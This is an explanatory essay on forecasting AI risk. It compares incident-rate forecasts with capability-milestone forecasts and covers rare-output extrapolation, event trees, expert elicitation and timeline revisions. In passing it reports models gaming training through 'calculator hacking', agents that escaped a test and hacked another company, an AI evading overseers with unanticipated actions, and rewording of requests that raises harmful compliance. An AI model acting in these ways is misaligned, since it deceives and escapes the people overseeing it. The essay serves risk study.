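If anything like this happened to an incident rate, even the exponential formula would give too low an estimate. Suppose the 50-year accident's rate doubled in the first year, quadrupled in the second and rose eightfold in the third. The chance of an accident within three years would be 48%, compared with 18% if the rate doubled every year.

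### How far forecasters can avoid it

One answer is to forecast only a short time ahead. In the table of growth rates, the chance within one year ranges only from 2.0% with no growth to 3.6% with yearly tripling, while the chance within five years ranges from 10% to 99%. This works well when the rate grows smoothly, but less well when it changes suddenly. If month-long agents have a 10% chance of arriving halfway through the coming year, the one-year chance of the accident in that example doubles from 2% to 4%. If they have a 50% chance, it rises to 12%. Short forecasts also don't help someone planning for the next ten years.

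Another answer is to re-estimate the rate often. Rootzén and Katz recommend regular updates for rivers, along with structures that engineers can strengthen later. Deciding how much old data to keep is difficult. If a rate has been doubling every year, its average over the past five years is only 28% of today's rate. The average over the past year is 72%, but a single year has fewer events to estimate from.

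Frequent updates work well when there are hundreds of incidents a year, but they are too slow to catch changes in the rate of rare accidents, and for the worst disasters an update after the first event comes too late. Suppose a forecaster expects two accidents a year and raises the estimate only after seeing at least five in one year, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If the true rate doubles to four, the forecaster has only a 37% chance of noticing in the first year.

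The most useful way to handle a changing rate is to make it conditional on exposure or capability. A forecaster could predict two incidents per million agent tasks instead of 40 incidents in 2029. Someone else can estimate the number of tasks, and if that estimate is wrong, the rate per task may still be right. A forecast conditional on capability would give one rate for agents that can work alone for a day and another for agents that can work alone for a month. People who disagree about when agents will be able to work alone for a month could still agree on both rates.

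Conditioning on exposure works well when companies publish how much people use their systems and harm per use changes slowly. Conditioning on capability is harder, because forecasters need to know which condition applies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anyone who needs a single number for 2029 still has to estimate the probability of each condition, which again requires a milestone forecast. If no system has reached a given level of capability, there are no incidents at that level to count, so even the conditional rate has to come from tests, scenarios or expert judgement.

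## Estimating rates before harm occurs: tests, scenarios and expert judgement

A new AI agent has no incidents to count before its release, but forecasters can still estimate a rate in two ways. They can test the agent and extrapolate from the results to its behaviour in use, or they can break a possible accident into steps and estimate how often each step will happen.

The simplest extrapolation from tests is one multiplication:

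expected failures = number of queries × failure probability

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to language models. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a billion queries will produce about 100,000 failures. The result depends on what counts as a failure. The paper compared models using 9,000 answers from each, and the gaps between them changed under broader definitions of failure that included, for example, gibberish.

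The formula is little help if the tests find no failures. By the rule of three, 9,000 harmless answers would put the upper limit at one failure in 3,000, or about 333,000 in a billion queries. Even that limit would be optimistic, because the 9,000 answers came from only 90 different prompts.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer 999 times and a bad one the thousandth time. A test that records one answer per query will usually miss this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed measuring how close each query comes to producing a bad answer and using the closest calls to forecast what will happen with many more queries. The method has five steps:

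1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model gives a bad answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Rank the scores to estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores is roughly a one-in-1,000 score, and the tenth highest is a one-in-100 score.
4. Plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to find the score that, say, one query in 100,000 would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

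Step 2 converts the probabilities to scores because a straight line through them would eventually rise above 1, the maximum possible probability. The score has no upper limit. It is −1.93 for a probability of 0.1%, 0.37 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%.

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

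ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

This is extreme-value theory with the shape parameter fixed at zero, so it assumes that the tail of the scores thins out exponentially.

In this invented example, one test query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of getting a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. A line through those two points gives the other rows of this table.

| One query in … | Score it exceeds | Chance of a bad answer | Source |
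|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | −1.07 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score. The developer might never have seen a bad answer in testing, but could expect the riskiest of a million queries to produce one about 5% of the time.

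The same line gives the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

#### How well it worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared the forecasts with results from larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

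They also compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were less accurate than one would expect from the 86% figure. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Those misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

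For most of these tests, a "bad answer" was one fixed sentence, because calculating how likely a model is to write a particular sentence takes little compute. A real user could get the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers repeatedly and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method was right 75% of the time when predicting whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

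### Measuring rare answers more cheaply

Estimating a rate by repeated sampling takes many samples when bad answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed with *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, collected answers from that version, and corrected their estimates for the change.

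Suppose a model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers would probably contain none. If the unsafe version gives bad answers half the time, 500 samples contain about 250. Each one then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If that ratio is 1/5,000 for every bad answer, the estimate is

(250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001

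which is the right rate. In practice the weights vary, and if the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with large weights can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore searched for a version that was unsafe enough to produce bad answers but still similar to the original. They matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The researchers also found that testing only one answer per request made models look much safer than they were. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

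Small changes in wording also affected the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. In one case, the chance rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request could therefore misestimate the risk by several orders of magnitude when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

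Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split probably put versions of most original requests in both groups. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

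### Do test rates match real use?

Both studies drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, but real users may ask for things that nobody included in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million queries. Ten billion user queries would contain about a hundred such prompts, but a test with a million prompts would probably contain none, so a line fitted to the test scores could not reveal them.

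Schwarzer and Niekum tried Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They traced the errors to three sources. The first is random noise in the test sample, which usually makes forecasts too high and may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. The second is that the tail may not be straight, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of prompt missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. They propose training models so that the models' worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60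 in two artificial settings, and by less on the toxic prompts.

#### OpenAI's comparison with real conversations

The most realistic check so far comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates.

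They did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three model releases, which gave 60 comparisons. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way models game their training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

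Across the 60 comparisons, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. The result for larger changes is encouraging, though the sample is small, because developers most need a forecast when a new model behaves differently.

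Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Using old conversations contributed less to the errors. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues therefore see many of the errors as fixable engineering problems.

The comparison covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out business customers and OpenAI's coding agent. It also provides little evidence about very rare behaviour, because the researchers set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour just below that threshold could still appear almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

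### From a bad answer to a harm

Test-based forecasts face two further problems. The first is that real attackers change their queries in response to a model's answers, but Jones and colleagues assumed they don't. Angell and colleagues' rewordings show how much attackers could gain from trying a few phrasings. A method that works well for ordinary users may therefore badly underestimate deliberate misuse.

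The other problem is that most bad answers don't hurt anybody. A user may ignore the answer, already know what it contains, or fail to carry out the plan. To estimate harm, a forecaster needs another factor:

harms = queries × chance of a bad answer × chance that a bad answer leads to harm

If a model answers a billion queries and one answer in 100,000 is bad, it will give 10,000 bad answers. If one in 100 of those leads to harm, the expected number of harms is 100, and if one in a million does, it is 0.01. Better tests of the model would hardly narrow this range, because they don't measure what people do with the answers.

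### Building a rate from steps

*Event trees* include those later steps. An event tree starts with something that could lead to an accident and branches at each point where the outcome could differ. Nuclear engineers use them in their probabilistic safety assessments. For one path through the tree, the calculation is

expected loss per year = attempts per year × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × loss per success

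Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose 10% of attackers get into a company's network, and 20% of all attackers are skilled enough to reach its most important systems once inside. If only skilled attackers get in, 10% of attackers can get in and reach those systems. Multiplying 10% by 20% would wrongly give 2%.

In this invented example, criminals use AI agents to attack hospitals' computer systems and demand a ransom. Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

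| Factor | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 200 | 50 to 800 |
| Attacker gets into the network | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Attacker then reaches critical systems | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Hospital can't restore its data | 25% | 12.5% to 50% |
| Loss per successful attack | $5 million | $1.25 million to $20 million |

The best estimates give one successful attack a year (200 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25) and a loss of $5 million a year. The estimated annual loss falls to $39,000 using the low end of every range and rises to $640 million using the high end.

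It's unlikely that every estimate is too high or too low at once. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The probabilities are uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction, and the number of attacks and the loss by a factor of 4. If the uncertainties are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the result is

exp(√[3 × (ln 2)² + 2 × (ln 4)²]) ≈ 10

so the 90% range is about $500,000 to $50 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, for instance because the forecaster underrates AI agents at every step, the range is again $39,000 to $640 million. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between.

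The inputs with the widest ranges add the most uncertainty to the estimate. Learning one of the three probabilities exactly would reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of 10 to a factor of 9, while learning the number of attacks exactly would reduce it to a factor of about 6. Even an excellent test of whether AI agents can break into hospital networks could therefore do little to improve the estimate of yearly losses.

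The average loss is also higher than the best estimate of $5 million a year, because the high values are much further from it than the low ones. If the errors are independent, the average is about $13 million a year. Two forecasters with the same best estimates can therefore report different expected losses just because one is less certain.

Accidents inside a company need a slightly different model, since a failure at one stage can make failures at later stages more likely or more costly. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* simulates a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. An analyst can replace a human-run stage with an AI-run one, simulate the whole chain many times, and compare the total losses. This helps isolate the effect of adding AI, although the distribution for the AI stage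 still depends on expert opinion.

### Asking experts about cyberattacks

The most detailed published event trees for AI harm concern cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of them, built at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, for scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each tree multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, taken from a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

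The researchers first used public data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on a hacking benchmark, which produces a forecast for a given level of AI capability.

#### How they asked

For the changes due to AI, they used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts make estimates, see anonymous feedback and revise their answers. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the main principles are repeated rounds, anonymity and controlled interaction. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI capability, every expert gave four numbers:

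- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates.

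Collecting expert estimates this way takes a lot of work. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five capability levels, so a full set would require 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The human experts therefore covered only that scenario. For the others, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

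To combine the human estimates, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This is better than mixing different experts' answers, which would hide connections between one expert's estimates. For example, an expert who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage.

#### How far they disagreed

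The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so these estimates were least certain for the most capable systems, which matter most for the future.

Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should usually be less certain of them. Murray and colleagues tested whether they were by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated that a factor's value with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently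 because they ignored the starting figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences multiplied, so in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. But eight of the nine scenarios relied on the simulated experts, so if the humans were right about ransomware, the other totals may be much too low.

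The AI systems available in late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced them in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how the experts expressed uncertainty. They gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original data, which lowered the average, just as greater certainty would lower the $13 million average in the hospital example.

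Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They argue that publishing numbers is still worthwhile because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree. That seems right, since two people who both call a risk "high" may not realise that one expects ten times as many attacks as the other.

### Events that nobody has imagined

An event tree covers only the accidents that the people who built it thought of. Even after decades of refinement, the models of US reactors missed some significant near-accidents. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into three groups: those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. It proposes writing detailed scenarios to keep moving events from the third group into the second.

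They want to counter the tendency to treat the worst event seen so far as the worst that could happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*. Anyone who had built beside Plum Creek to withstand the worst flood up to 1964 would have been very badly prepared for the flood of 1965.

New records are common even when nothing about the danger has changed. Suppose there have been n independent incidents, all with severities drawn from the same distribution. The chance that the worst of the next m incidents exceeds the worst so far is

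m / (n + m)

because the largest of all n + m incidents is equally likely to be any one of them. If the number of incidents per year has always doubled, the next year will bring about as many as all previous years combined. There is then a 50% chance that it will bring the worst incident yet, even if AI systems become no more dangerous per incident.

#### Separating writers from underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues take as their model a US government exercise for terrorism insurance. Each year, the government describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much they would lose. One scenario was a car bomb containing radioactive material at a specified street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with the wind from the southwest. Insurers could use these details to work out which of their customers' buildings and workers would be affected.

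For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed scenario and a separate group of underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The agency then adds the result to the estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the new total and repeats the process with another scenario. The total is the sum of each kind of event's rate multiplied by its average loss, as in the compound Poisson model.

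Suppose, with invented numbers, that known kinds of AI accident cost $100 million a year. Scenario writers describe a new kind that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion. This adds $200 million to the expected annual cost, for a total of $300 million. An analyst who relied on past losses and a vague sense of other dangers, and so counted only a quarter of the new risk, would estimate $150 million.

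Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to stop a vivid story from seeming likely just because it is vivid. A writer's job is to produce a frightening, coherent scenario, while an underwriter can say that it would almost never happen. This works only if the underwriters are good at recognising implausible disasters. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are over-anxious too, one inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason.

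The terrorism exercise is also a limited precedent, because insurers mainly have to estimate losses, and estimating probabilities is harder. The exact Atlanta attack, at that corner and that minute, had practically no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to decide which attacks are similar enough to count and estimate the chance that any of them happens. If two scenarios cover some of the same disasters, summing their probabilities counts those disasters twice.

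Carpenter and colleagues prove that, in their model, an analyst who doesn't use scenarios will underestimate the expected losses. But the proof measures that analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates. The model allows for random errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate new dangers, each additional scenario could make the total less accurate. The researchers note that there is no "reality check" when the catastrophe hasn't happened.

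Carpenter and colleagues list several other limitations. Disasters may cluster after somebody discovers a new method of attack, but the basic model treats them as independent. Scenario writers may keep varying familiar stories. Criminals could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system trying to evade human control might choose actions that its overseers hadn't imagined. The researchers therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for other experts to find mistakes in them.

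### What evidence could show that the numbers are right?

Experts can agree on an estimate that is wrong, and Murray and colleagues point out that all of their experts could be far from the true value. Experts who read the same reports may also make the same mistakes, so a second panel that reached the same answer would add less evidence than it seems to.

The early steps of an event tree are easier to check because they happen more often. In the hospital example, the best estimates imply 20 break-ins a year, of which four reach critical systems and one causes a major loss. If hospitals reported 60 break-ins in the first year, the forecaster would know that the estimate of either the number of attacks or the chance of getting in was too low, without waiting for more major losses. This check only works if hospitals report attacks that do little damage. Murray and colleagues found that such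 data are scarce, because attackers publish very little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

Developers could check test-based rates as OpenAI did, by recording predictions before release and publishing the real rates afterwards. They would also need to follow up on some of the bad answers to find out what happened next. For a coding agent, a company could record how often a forbidden action deletes data or exposes a password, and how often a safeguard stops it. Following up on a chatbot's bad advice would be much harder, since the developer rarely learns what the user did.

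Single estimates for very rare disasters are almost impossible to check. If underwriters give a scenario a 1% chance per year, ten years without it are 90% likely if they are right and 99% likely if the true chance is 0.1%. Estimates for many scenarios are easier to check together. With 100 independent scenarios at 1% each, about one should happen every year, and the chance of none in five years is only 0.7%. Five years with none would therefore be strong evidence that the estimates were too high on average, but wouldn't show which ones were.

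That check covers only scenarios that somebody has written. To find out how much the writers miss, researchers could compare old scenarios with later events. For instance, they could collect the AI disaster scenarios published before July 2026 and count how many described an agent that escapes a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's models did that month. They would need to include the scenarios that never came true, because a large enough collection will always contain one that looks prophetic.

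## Which kind of forecast can be checked

Incident rates should be easier to forecast correctly than the dates of milestones if forecasters can find and correct their mistakes about rates sooner. That advantage is large for common incidents but disappears for disasters that happen once in several decades. A forecast of a milestone in the next few years is easier to check than a forecast of how often such disasters occur.

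### How much data a check needs

Suppose one forecaster expects 100 incidents a year and another expects 200. To compare them, divide the probability of the observed count under one forecast by its probability under the other. For k incidents in t years, the Poisson formula gives

ln(likelihood ratio) = k × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) × t

where λ₁ is the higher rate and λ₀ the lower. Every incident is evidence for the higher rate, and every day without one is evidence for the lower. If the higher rate is correct, k averages λ₁t, so the expected value is

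t × [λ₁ × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)]

For rates of 200 and 100, the part in brackets is 200 × 0.693 − 100, or 38.6 a year. Someone who first thinks the two forecasts are equally likely reaches odds of 20 to 1 when the total is ln 20, or about 3. That takes an average of 3/38.6 of a year, or 28 days.

| Rates to tell apart (per year) | Time to reach 20 to 1 if the higher is right | If the lower is right |
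|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 28 days | 36 days |
| 10 and 20 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 1 and 2 | 8 years | 10 years |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 78 years | 98 years |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 780 years | 980 years |

Every row requires the same number of incidents, about 16 if the higher rate is right and 10 if the lower one is. The rows differ only in how long that many incidents take to occur. In the last row, telling a once-in-50-years accident from a once-in-100-years accident would take roughly 800 years.

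Even for common incidents, forecasts can be checked quickly only when forecasters disagree a lot. Distinguishing a rate of 100 incidents a year from 110 takes about six years, and the true rate will probably have changed by more than 10% by then. If incidents come in clusters of ten, the 28-day check takes about nine months. Because editors keep adding old cases, a checkable forecast must name the database and the date on which someone will read the total. The hackathon winners did not give that date.

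### Why saying "almost never" looks good

Track records can also mislead when events are rare. Sempere describes a world with a 2% chance each year of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic. Forecasters who say the chance is about zero will look better than those who correctly say 2% until a catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average.

The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, shows the size of the effect. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% every year, another puts it at 0.1%, and the catastrophe occurs in year 50.

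| | Says 2% | Says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in each quiet year | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Total after 49 quiet years | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Penalty in the year of the catastrophe | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Total after 50 years | 4.9 | 7.0 |

Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster correctly says 2% while another says nearly zero. If the catastrophe first happens in year 50, the better forecaster has the worse score for 49 years and the better score only in the last. Over a 20-year career, there is a 67% chance that the catastrophe never happens and the worse forecaster retires with the better score. Even after the catastrophe, their Brier scores, which add up the squared gap between forecast and outcome each year, barely differ. The 50-year totals are 0.98 for the better forecaster and 1.00 for the worse one, where lower is better.

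### What a single milestone can tell us

A milestone forecast can be checked only once, but that one check can be informative if forecasters disagreed strongly. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will reach some capability by the end of 2027 and another gives 10%. If AI reaches it by then, the odds shift by a factor of 6 in favour of the first forecaster. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 2.25 in favour of the second. By comparison, if two forecasters disagree about whether a kind of disaster happens once or twice a year, a year of data shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.5.

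All this depends on people agreeing that the milestone has been reached, and they often don't. Sempere's collaborator Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in use on forecasting questions. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. Because Benaich's report gives no definition, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap between the two forecasts comes from disagreement about AI and how much from different meanings of AGI.

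The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions each year and counts a prediction as a hit only if every part of it came true. Of the previous year's ten predictions, two were hits, three were misses and five were partly right.

A narrow definition avoids such disputes but may miss what people care about. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers. One compromise is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this costs more and is tedious for forecasters.

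People can also disagree about what counts toward a rate, such as whether a robotaxi in the wrong lane is an incident. But one doubtful case among 362 barely changes the rate, while a forecast of a single milestone can't be checked if people disagree about whether the milestone was reached.

### How milestone forecasts have done

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities mostly underestimated how fast they would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and Todd himself.

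| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
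| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The researchers expected the maths result to take about thirty years, and it took less than two. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

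The five misses are related. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who got this wrong would have predicted progress that was too slow on nearly everything in the table. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

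Famous predictions have tended to expect too much of AI too soon. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones and counted one success, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which makes bold claims more likely to be included. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, with things they expected in six months taking six to 18. Whether forecasters appear to expect progress too early or too late therefore depends a great deal on who is in the sample.

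There is less evidence about longer forecasts. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy on world politics fell towards chance about five years out. Forecasts of slow-moving political variables appeared more accurate in a 2023 study, with a Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years. But that score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the events happen. If 8% of the events in a set happen, someone who forecasts 8% every time also scores about 0.07, without knowing anything about the individual cases.

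#### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has publicly revised its dates several times, so readers can see how one milestone forecast changed as evidence came in. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The group considered that the most likely year, though the authors' median dates were somewhat later.

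Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August the group's dates had hardly changed and they felt "somewhat more confident".

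Less than three months later, it made its largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even the fastest version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. In August, the most optimistic of them had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In the same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

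Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, so a revision isn't a failure in itself. But events with under a 4% chance should happen less than once in 25 tries, and this one happened right after the group had become more confident. That suggests the August model was overconfident, though Lifland and colleagues weren't sure what had gone wrong in it.

They then tried several methods of extending the latest data, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's own reports. The new forecast should be easy to check soon unless a slowdown happens, in which case nobody could tell whether the date had been right.

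### The case for milestone forecasts

The best argument for milestone forecasts is that capabilities follow measurable trends. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, gets a new data point with almost every major model. A forecast built on that trend can be checked many times before the milestone arrives, which was supposed to be the advantage of forecasting rates. Kokotajlo's group used the trend this way in April, when new models kept to the faster trend and the group shortened its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

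However, measuring the trend can't show how long a task AI must be able to complete to reach the milestone. Kokotajlo had assumed that replacing software engineers would require AI that could complete three-year tasks. In April he cut that to one year, largely because a new model impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August the group was no longer sure that any finite task length would be enough.

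Some detailed scenarios have done well anyway. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote one called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take it for a "basically reasonable history" of the following four years. People remember this scenario because it turned out well, so on its own it is weak evidence. But Kokotajlo then led *AI 2027*, which his group published before anyone knew the outcome. Todd estimates that events since then have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described, which makes luck a less likely explanation for both results.

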